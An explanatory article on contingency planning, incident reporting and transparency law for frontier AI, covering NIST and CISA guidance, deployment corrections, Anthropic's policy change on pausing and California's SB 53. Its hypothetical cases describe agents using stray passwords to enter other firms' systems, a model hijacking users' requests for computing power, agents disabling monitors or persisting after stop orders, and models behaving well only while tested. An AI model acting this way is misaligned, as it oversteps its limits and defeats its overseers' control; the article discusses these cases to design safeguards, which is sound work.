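# Contingency plans and transparency duties for high-risk AI systems before deployment

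## What contingency plans and transparency duties are

A contingency plan for an AI system sets out in advance who does what if the system causes harm or escapes its limits. A transparency duty requires the system's developer to tell regulators, the people affected, rival developers or the general public what it knows about the risks. Engineers have written contingency plans for ordinary computer systems for decades, but laws on the most capable AI models are much newer. Kwon and Casper (2026) report in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that EU obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, California enacted SB 53 the following month, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December.

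Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent, a program that can use a computer much as a person does. The agent opens files, browses the web, sends email and runs code, and its user may check on it only once an hour. Before release, the company has to work out what could go wrong. The agent might delete the wrong folder, or it might find a password in a document and use it to log in to another firm's system because that was the quickest way to finish the job. The company also has to work out who can switch the agent off at three on a Sunday morning, whether that person needs an executive's permission first, and whether it can stop copies already running on customers' machines. Finally, it has to establish whether it must tell the customer, the other firm, a government office, its competitors or the newspapers, and how soon.

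### Contingency plans and risk assessment

The purpose of risk assessment is to identify what could go wrong and prevent it. The company's engineers estimate how likely the agent is to misuse a password and how bad the result would be, then take precautions, such as keeping passwords out of its reach. A contingency plan covers what to do if those precautions fail. Its writers assume that the agent has got into the other firm's system anyway, and they decide what staff will do in the next hour, day and month.

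NIST, the US government's standards agency, has long used the term "contingency planning" for ordinary information technology. *Contingency Planning Guide for Information Technology Systems* (Swanson, Wohl and colleagues) describes it as interim measures to recover services after an emergency, for example by moving operations to another site. A bulletin from NIST (2002) also gives quick recovery as the goal. The priorities are somewhat different for AI. After a flood in a data center, the priority is to get the system running again, but an AI agent that is doing damage needs to be stopped first, and restarting it may be the riskiest step.

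Prevention and contingency planning overlap. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, NIST's current guide to handling computer security incidents, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) point out that the same preparatory work can prevent some incidents and reduce the impact of others. For example, an AI agent that can open only one folder will have fewer and smaller accidents. The guide says that incident policies usually state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and that senior leaders may keep that decision for critical services. Because nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation, it suggests writing them for the most common types of incident and for anything staff may need in a hurry.

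In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published related guidance for organizations that adopt agents, jointly with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance's main instruction, as quoted by TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, is to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

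### The incident cycle

Security teams usually describe incident response as a cycle. NIST's older version had four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. It suited a time when incidents were rare and teams resolved most within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months, so organizations should often share lessons as they find them instead of waiting for the review.

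*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), a voluntary guide from NIST, NSA and CISA, divides the work for AI agents into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The invented company's staff would build a way to cut off the agent and rehearse using it. A monitor would flag the strange login. Staff would then block the agent's access and save the logs, check that its limits hold before restarting it, and notify the other firm, the government and the public. Reporting is listed last but will often happen earlier, because a legal deadline can pass while engineers are still working on containment.

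How well the older cycle fits AI is a matter of some doubt. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued in an abstract that NIST (2026) published for a May workshop that every phase needs rethinking when the thing under attack is a model or an autonomous agent. More than 400 people took part in that workshop, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice of the resulting report, lists an update of the general incident guidelines as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies had adopted by October 2026 where most other writers have "AI".)

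Part of the difficulty is that an AI system can be either the target of an incident or its cause. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the same workshop, separates attacks on AI, such as the theft of a model, from harm that results when people misuse an AI system or when it malfunctions. The October guide concentrates on the narrower category of control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed action that compromises its operator's limits or oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a malicious web page tricks the invented company's agent into emailing out private files, that is an attack rather than a control incident. It is a control incident if the agent picks up the stray password on its own initiative, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that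 stopped short of an incident but could foreseeably have become one, for example because the password had expired.

Other definitions of an incident are broader. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a case that each frontier system is safe from a national security standpoint before releasing it to the public. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in that case. The expired password might well count under this definition if the company had claimed that its agent would never try such a thing.

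### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The clearest attempt to distinguish them is *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a May brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

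| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all the participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the situation |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight of safety and security | Containment and repair |
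| Who takes part | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

If the invented company discovers before release that a certain kind of hidden instruction gets past its filters and warns other developers, that is information sharing, which is normally voluntary. Filing a formal notice with a government office after the login is incident reporting, which a law or agreement usually requires. Blocking the agent and tracing what it read is incident response.

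The Forum worries that a badly written rule for one of these activities will undermine another. Companies will share less if sharing an early warning triggers a legal duty to report, and engineers will send in guesses if a deadline assumes they already know the cause. Requiring reports also doesn't by itself give the receiving office the staff to act on them. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing and keep mandatory reports for precisely defined events.

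These are reasonable points, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to do the reporting, and narrow definitions and longer deadlines suit them. The 2025 incident-regime proposal would instead have developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate emergency containment if needed.

Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that governments should first decide what action a report is meant to drive, then derive its deadline and contents from that. A report meant to help contain an incident has to arrive fast and can be short, while one meant to teach the industry something can wait until the engineers understand the cause. A regulator can ask for both, one after the other. In ordinary cybersecurity, rules have piled up without such a plan. Healey cites a US government count of 22 federal agencies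 with their own cyber reporting requirements, only three of which accept another agency's form.

### Who needs to know

A regulator can compare notices from several companies, organize help in an emergency, and ask questions that a company would not answer in public. The main risk to the company is legal, because a candid report may start an investigation. Affected parties need to know so that they can protect themselves. If an AI agent entered another firm's system, for example, that firm can change its passwords and find out what the agent copied. But the firm's lawyers will also read the notice, which is close to an admission.

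Other developers' models may have the same weakness. Telling those developers about it gives competitors useful knowledge and raises questions under antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between rivals. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement meant to limit both problems. It covers only information about vulnerabilities, threats to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and recipients may use it only for safety and security.

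Public disclosure helps outside scrutiny the most, because it gives anyone a record to check a company's later conduct against, but it also carries the widest risks. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, examine these risks for models that developers use in-house. Details of how a company uses its models can reveal its research strategy to competitors. A description of its safeguards can help attackers get around them, and could even help a model that is pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They propose giving the public high-level summaries, sometimes after a delay, and giving regulators and trusted outside evaluators the sensitive details through secure channels or under confidentiality agreements.

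Some evidence suggests that outsiders with close access find things that companies miss. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of the AI evaluation organization METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Under grading, however, people who see only a summary cannot check it, so the public has to rely on a regulator or evaluator with the time, skill and independence to read the full version. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that grading still has drawbacks for the company, because the people who see the details may not like them.

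### Two meanings of "high-risk"

EU law classifies AI systems as high-risk mainly by how they are used. A system is high-risk if it is used in a listed sensitive area, such as recruitment, or as a safety component of a regulated product. A fairly simple program that ranks job applications can therefore be high-risk.

People also use "high-risk" for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Here the concern is what the model can do, regardless of who uses it or why. Because capability is hard to measure in advance, laws often identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The two groups can overlap, for instance when an employer screens applicants with a product built on a frontier model.

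Of the cases that follow, only the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems define "high-risk" by how a system is used. The laws of California, New York and Illinois, the EU Code of Practice, the July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models) and the US agencies' October guidance all concern frontier models or agents built on them. For China's national emergency plan, "high-risk" is used loosely to mean an AI system that could do serious harm.

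### When a duty begins

Engineers first train a model by adjusting it on large amounts of data. In evaluation, they test what it can do and how it behaves, often by giving it tools and long tasks. Staff then use the model inside the company, where it may help build the next model. After that, the company releases it and customers use it. These stages overlap, since engineers can test a model during training and internal use continues after release.

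Many legal duties begin at deployment or when a company places a product on the market. This timing is practical because release has a publicly visible date and greatly increases the number of people exposed, and because waiting until then leaves researchers free to experiment. Kwon and Casper trace this timing to product regulation, which assumes that development and deployment are separate periods and that the danger comes from outside use.

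Neither assumption holds well for frontier models. Kwon and Casper report that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Outsiders also see very little of internal models. A released model produces complaints, press coverage and independent research, but a regulator may not even know that an internal one exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before testing begins.

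Laws and bills differ on whether they cover a developer's internal use of an AI system. A US federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only after external release. The California and New York laws mention internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that they leave important terms undefined. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Kwon and Casper think this wording points toward covering internal use, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could eventually approve or refuse the release of potentially high-risk models, with tests both during and after training.

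A law that extends duties to internal use has to settle how much change to a model calls for a new assessment, because companies can modify an internal model continuously, without the numbered versions that customers expect. It also has to define internal use. Many writers count only models that nobody outside the company can access. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out a publicly sold model that also writes training code for its successor. They define internal use by the task instead, and include any model whose work materially shapes the company's research, development or infrastructure.

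Many of the incidents of 2026 happened during training, testing or internal use. If the invented company's agent had found the password in a test two months before its release, it would still have entered the other firm's system, but a duty that began at release would not yet have applied. The October guide covers such cases because it defines a control incident by what the agent does, at any point in "development, evaluation, or use", but companies don't have to follow the guide.

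## What a developer's contingency plan contains

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, contains an early full template for a developer's plan. It dates from September 2023, two years before California enacted SB 53. The paper assumes that testing will miss some dangerous models. Some problems appear only when a model is exposed to hostile users and unfamiliar software, and a model might recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Models can also become more capable after release. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company raises the number of prompts customers can send per hour, which makes long-running agents practical for the first time. Journalists later discover that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilize a small country's government.

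### Ways to restrict a model

A deployment correction is any restriction a developer places on a model after releasing it. O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds, which developers can combine.

The narrowest measures apply to particular users. Blocking an account stops one person from misusing the invented company's agent without affecting other customers. But that person may open another account or reach the agent through another company's product, where the developer often can't tell one end user from another. A developer can also cut off everyone except the customers on a prepared list (an allowlist), which might include emergency services.

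Frequency limits cap the number of prompts, actions or users. They reduce the scale of any harm and give staff more time to notice it, but they don't prevent any single act. An agent limited to ten actions an hour can still use one of them to log in to another firm's system. The limits also make customers with large jobs wait much longer, and products that need fast responses may stop working.

Capability restrictions limit what the model can produce or do on its own. The developer might filter out text that looks like malware, stop the agent from setting itself new goals, or shorten its context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Filters also block some legitimate work, and a shorter context window breaks any prompt that exceeds the new limit. Retraining may help, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that the usual method, reinforcement learning from human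 feedback, only steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability.

Developers can also restrict how a model is used, either by banning it from high-stakes applications such as self-driving cars or by taking away its tools. For an agent, removing tools is often the best first step, because an agent that can't browse or log in can't get into anyone else's system. Customers lose the part of the product that saves them the most work, but the agent can still draft documents for them. A ban on applications is harder to enforce because the developer has to know what its customers are doing.

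The last resort is shutdown. The developer can take the model off the market, cut the power to its servers, delete it, or rule out any new release until an independent reviewer approves. This stops every copy under the developer's control, along with every product that customers have built on the model, and in some industries an outage could lead to deaths. Microsoft and Meta have each shut down a chatbot, but hardly anyone depended on either one yet. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up.

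The template relies heavily on allowlists to protect customers who can't do without the model, but two of its hypothetical cases give reason for some caution. In one, a company considers keeping approved customers connected while it deals with a wave of attacks, but decides against it because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts. In another, an automatic shutdown spares a small group of essential users, and the model keeps giving them faulty answers to about 15% of their requests. A customer that can't tolerate an outage may not be able to tolerate a malfunctioning model either, so it needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the model.

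### Preparing the plan and using it

O'Brien and colleagues adapt NIST's older incident cycle into four steps: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Most of the work comes in preparation, when the developer lists the ways its model could do serious harm, decides what evidence would show that each is happening, and plans a response to that evidence. For biological weapons, the evidence might be that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Staff would then call an emergency meeting, restrict the model to safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous generation of the model.

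The plan also has to specify who can act. Some responses have to be automatic because a person would be too slow. For example, nobody can take back a pathogen design once a filter has let it through. Other responses call for judgment, and for these the paper suggests that several people should be able to order a stop. It bases this on the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line halt production.

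In an invented example, a model starts returning answers at one in the morning that have nothing to do with customers' questions. More than 3% of responses draw complaints, which triggers the automatic shutdown described above. By five o'clock, the security team has worked out that the strange answers all concern biology, and concludes that someone has hacked the system. The team's leader checks the plan and orders a full shutdown without waking the chief executive or the head of security. Tests later show that the model itself was responsible. It had been hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power for a task that one user had given it.

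In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, because these systems are so complicated that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The plan covers whether to switch the system off, restrict it or keep it running under watch during those weeks. It therefore has to work when nobody knows whether an attacker, a customer's mistake or the model caused the failure. An attack is often the wrong guess, since In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents found that 95% were unintentional.

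Brennen also lists nine topics for a company's response policy. Several concern people, including who makes decisions during an incident and who is accountable for the response, who may not be the same person. Others concern evidence, such as how staff reproduce an incident and how they keep a reliable record of who has handled the affected data. Another is the choice between surveillance and interdiction, meaning whether to watch the problem or stop it. O'Brien and colleagues mention the same choice, since defenders sometimes learn more about an intruder who doesn't know they are watching. Watching a thief in a computer network makes sense for that reason, but watching an AI agent while it changes other people's files is much riskier.

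Monitoring can be too sensitive. If staff get hundreds of false alarms, they stop treating alarms as emergencies, and if false alarms shut the model down, customers leave. O'Brien and colleagues would therefore set a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. They also distinguish between containing an incident and repairing the problem. Disabling an account may contain an incident, but if the user has already circulated a pathogen design from the model, the developer can only stop the model from giving one to someone else.

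Recovery can be the most dangerous step because it is when the developer turns the model back on. The paper calls for an extremely high bar for restarting a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, with outside testers involved if possible. It also points out that many business contracts guarantee a minimum uptime, which gives the developer a reason to restart too soon. The developer should write an exception for emergencies into these contracts and agree on refunds and fallbacks in advance.

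### Models that the developer doesn't control

Nearly all of these responses assume that customers reach the model through the developer's own servers. If a developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model, people can download it and run it on their own machines. They can then remove filters, ignore usage limits and retrain it. The developer can take down the download page but can't recall existing copies. O'Brien and colleagues say their restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open models. A developer also loses this control if someone steals the weights, and can lose it if a business partner hosts its own copy, unless the partner's contract requires it to follow the developer's emergency decisions.

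The paper acknowledges good reasons to give outsiders more than superficial access, including research on a model's risks. It recommends looking for alternatives that preserve some of those benefits while leaving the developer in control.

A plan for an open model can still include an agreement with the main cloud companies on whom to call and what evidence the companies need. Cloud companies own most of the large computing clusters, so anyone who wants to run a big model for many users will probably rent space from one of them. An appendix to the paper suggests that these companies check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power, keep a direct line open to law enforcement, and shut down harmful deployments. These measures would miss small copies on private machines, and tracing an incident to a particular customer can take forensic work.

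The developer can also restrict any version it hosts, publish a corrected model, and warn the businesses it knows are using the old one, although they can ignore the warning. Other companies can prepare defenses. In the paper's case about a wave of attacks, the attackers use a leaked model to get past another company's filters, and that company trains its detection systems against a copy of the same model. These measures help limit the damage, but the developer can't reverse publication, so the most important decision for an open model is whether to publish it.

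### What companies' frameworks cover

Many leading developers now publish safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 requires the largest to do so. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve of these frameworks. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, eight included conditions for halting development, and only Cohere's included neither. Both counts had risen by one since the March edition, the first because of xAI and the second because of NVIDIA.

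In these plans, "halting" mostly means holding a model back because its safeguards aren't ready for what it can do. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment when a model reaches its "High" level of capability, and during development when it reaches "Critical". This goes further than the 2023 template in that it can apply to a model nobody outside the company has used. But it has little to do with stopping an agent that is already doing damage. Neither emergency response nor withdrawal after release is among the nine common elements METR identified, although METR (2025) included a section on readiness for serious incidents in its own sample framework.

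Companies don't publish their response plans in full, but some details appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an index that compares AI developers. OpenAI told the institute that it had staff on call, thresholds for escalation, and the ability to roll back a model worldwide or restrict its tools. It had used rollback after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and at least one live drill in the past year. It had also tested rollback on models in internal use, so its preparations don't depend entirely on a release date.

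Z.ai said it could complete a worldwide rollback within 12 hours. That would be fast enough for a model that flatters people but far too slow for an agent with access to bank accounts. O'Brien and colleagues note that faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour in 2012.

In November 2025, the institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic has since published a compliance framework for SB 53, separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that covers its response to safety incidents. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary, and the company rewrote the part about pausing in February 2026.

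### Anthropic's change of policy on pausing

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. METR's December survey still counted this version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it and separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new policy moved many of the stronger safeguards into the second category and dropped the general commitment to pause.

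Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. The policy says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

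Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial left the matter unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as protection of model weights against the most capable state hackers.

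Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and had pushed for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that good binding commitments are harder to write than he once thought because the field changes fast, and that bad ones can lead staff to follow the letter of a rule at the expense of its purpose. He thinks a unilateral pause could someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want the company bound to one in advance. He also says Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself.

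That impression explains much of the reaction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any AI company's safety promises. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, point out that a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to reach the same capabilities. Even so, they think the change makes the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and a report that admits to high risk while the company carries on will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without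 the new transparency measures.

Those measures include a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and it must explain why Anthropic thinks it should continue. Williams and Freund came to see the new policy more favorably because of these reports, and because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still object that Anthropic mostly reviews itself, since outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

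Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, roughly one that could greatly speed up AI research. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause at other times, and a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

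Considering a pause is weaker than planning one, because a contingency plan is meant to settle the hard decision before the emergency. Anthropic has now left most of that decision for later. Its argument about competitors is serious when a pause would last months. The argument is much weaker when a faulty product needs to come offline for two days, because no competitor would take the lead in that time. The February change therefore doesn't justify other companies leaving out the kind of plan described below.

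### A worked plan

The table below applies the template to the invented company's agent. The numbers are all illustrative, and a real company would have to set its own by testing its product and talking to its customers. The "duty lead" is whoever is in charge of the security team on that shift.

| Warning sign | Severity | Action | Who can order it | Time limit | Fallback for customers | Condition for resuming |
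|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries a password that nobody gave it, and the login fails | 1 | Stop that session and save the logs | The monitor, automatically; an analyst reviews the case | 1 minute to stop, 4 hours to review | The customer finishes the task by hand | The analyst finds the source of the password and blocks the agent from it |
| The agent gets into an outside system, or level 1 occurs at 5 customers in a week | 2 | Remove login and browsing tools for all customers | Duty lead | 30 minutes | The agent drafts the steps and a person carries them out | The agent repeats the failed tasks 1,000 times in a sealed test without the fault |
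| The agent copies or changes data in an outside system | 3 | Stop the agent for all customers and cancel its passwords | Duty lead, without asking an executive | 15 minutes | An older version, if tests show that it lacks the fault; otherwise ordinary software | Staff know the cause, and outside testers can't reproduce the fault |
| The agent disables a monitor, or copies keep running after a stop order | 4 | Cut power and network access to the servers; withdraw related models | Duty lead or the cloud company's duty engineer | 5 minutes | Ordinary software and human staff only | The chief executive and an independent reviewer both approve; otherwise the company retires the model |

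Suppose that at 3:02 on Sunday morning a monitor detects that the agent has logged in to a supplier's system with a password from an old email. The duty lead has until 3:32 to remove the login tools. At 3:10 the logs show that the agent has also downloaded the supplier's customer list. That raises the incident to level 3, and the duty lead has until 3:25 to stop the agent everywhere, even though nobody knows yet why it happened. A firm that relies on the agent to run its payroll moves to the older version, which is possible only because engineers have already checked that version for the same fault. The developer still has to tell the supplier, but that shouldn't delay the shutdown.

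The plan has some weak points. An agent that misuses passwords once a month at each of several customers would never reach the level 2 threshold, so someone also has to look for slow patterns. The five-minute limit at level 4 is realistic only if staff have practiced with the cloud company, and the US agencies' October 2026 guidance also includes rehearsal. Nothing in the table requires the agent to be on sale, so the company could adopt the same plan on the first day of testing, with its own engineers in place of customers. The supplier would welcome it just as much then.

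### Whether a company would use it

The obvious objection is that commercial pressure will stop a developer from using its plan. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge most of this problem. A company that withdraws a model loses income and perhaps its reputation, and its customers may move permanently to a less cautious competitor. The company can also give in to the pressure without breaking its own rules, by setting the thresholds so high that nothing ever reaches them.

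Past withdrawals don't show whether a company would take its main source of income offline for a month because of evidence that its own experts disagreed about. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update, but its users got an earlier version back, so the disruption was fairly small. Tay and Galactica had few customers. Anthropic's reasoning in February suggests that at least one safety-minded company would be reluctant to take such a step.

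The objection is weaker against the lower levels of the worked plan. Stopping one session costs the company almost nothing and happens automatically. Removing the login tools annoys customers, but leaving them on after the agent has broken into a supplier's system risks lawsuits, so the company's lawyers will probably support the duty lead. The objection is stronger at level 3. The authority to act without an executive helps on Sunday morning, provided that the company doesn't punish people for false alarms, but on Tuesday the sales director will ask when the product is coming back. That pressure will fall mainly on the last column of the table, which is why levels 3 and 4 require the agreement of someone outside the company.

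O'Brien and colleagues suggest several ways to change the incentives. Developers could contribute to a common fund that covers part of the loss when one of them has to withdraw a model, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. Customers could agree in their contracts to keep a fallback ready, which would make each withdrawal less damaging. Governments could require response plans and punish companies that fail to follow them. US rules already require applicants for a nuclear plant operating license to submit emergency plans.

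## California's SB 53

California's SB 53 is close to what O'Brien and colleagues asked of governments. Since January 2026, it has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework that covers incident response, and the state can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework. But each company decides most of what it commits to in its framework.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024 with a bill, SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Their developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and be able to shut down any model they controlled. An analysis for a California Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

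According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the debate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. CalMatters reported that he argued it would curtail innovation and that he formed a group of academic experts at the same time. Newsom released the group's final work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the following June (Governor of California, 2025). Its principles are based on what the experts call "trust but verify". Three weeks later, Wiener expanded another of his bills, SB 53, to put the group's recommendations into law (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

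In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of the idea by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

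The legislature removed much of the bill's oversight before passing it. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee added a duty for developers to disclose whether they could shut down their models in a critical incident, but the final law omits it. A later California Assembly analysis lists other changes made to satisfy opponents, including the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030. The annual revenue threshold for large companies also rose from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

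Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Without audits, California verifies companies' claims mainly through incident reports, whistleblowers, and the attorney general's power to sue over false statements.

### Who has to comply

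GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law as Newsom signed it. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

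Every frontier developer has to publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, notify the state of critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers, a category that depends on revenue, have to publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments. The revenue test exempts small companies, but it also exempts well-funded ones with little revenue. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors and had $50 million in revenue last year could train the most capable model in the world without publishing a framework.

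Most of these duties depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of the model, will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

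- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information already publicly available in similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The words "single incident" could exclude much more. If an agent does $10 million of damage at each of 200 companies over a year, the total is $2 billion, but a lawyer could argue that these were 200 separate incidents, each far below the limit.

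### What the safety framework must contain

A large developer's framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework;
2. setting and testing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. reducing the risks that those tests find;
4. reviewing the tests and precautions before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
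5. using outside parties to assess risks and precautions;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The eighth item is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a contingency plan. It doesn't require a company to say who may order a shutdown, how quickly staff must act, what customers will use instead, or whether anyone has rehearsed the response. A company could probably comply with a paragraph about convening a response team and taking proportionate action. The item also covers only critical safety incidents. Nearly everything in the plan above for the invented company's agent would be optional.

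But once a company has published its framework, it has to follow it. This gives legal force to promises that were previously voluntary, and makes detailed promises risky. If the invented company promises to disable its agent within 15 minutes and takes 40, it has broken the law, while a competitor that promised to act "promptly" probably hasn't. A cautious lawyer will prefer the vaguer wording. The public then learns less about the plan, and staff may too, unless the company keeps a detailed version in private.

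Companies can also change the commitments in their frameworks without the state's permission. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause from a separate, voluntary policy, but SB 53 would have allowed the same change to a legally required framework as long as the company published its justification.

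### What a developer tells the public at release

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A developer can include all of this in the system card or model card, the technical document that usually accompanies a model.

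The developer doesn't have to explain in its transparency report what it will do if the model goes wrong. Outsiders may also get no time to object, because the company can publish the report at the same moment customers get access. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone outside the company for use, modification or copying, but giving it to an outside tester doesn't count. The invented company could therefore test its agent for months, with real passwords and a live internet connection, before it had to publish a transparency report.

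Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to an unredacted audit on request. SB 53 contains no similar right to the redacted material, though the attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

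### Reports on internal use

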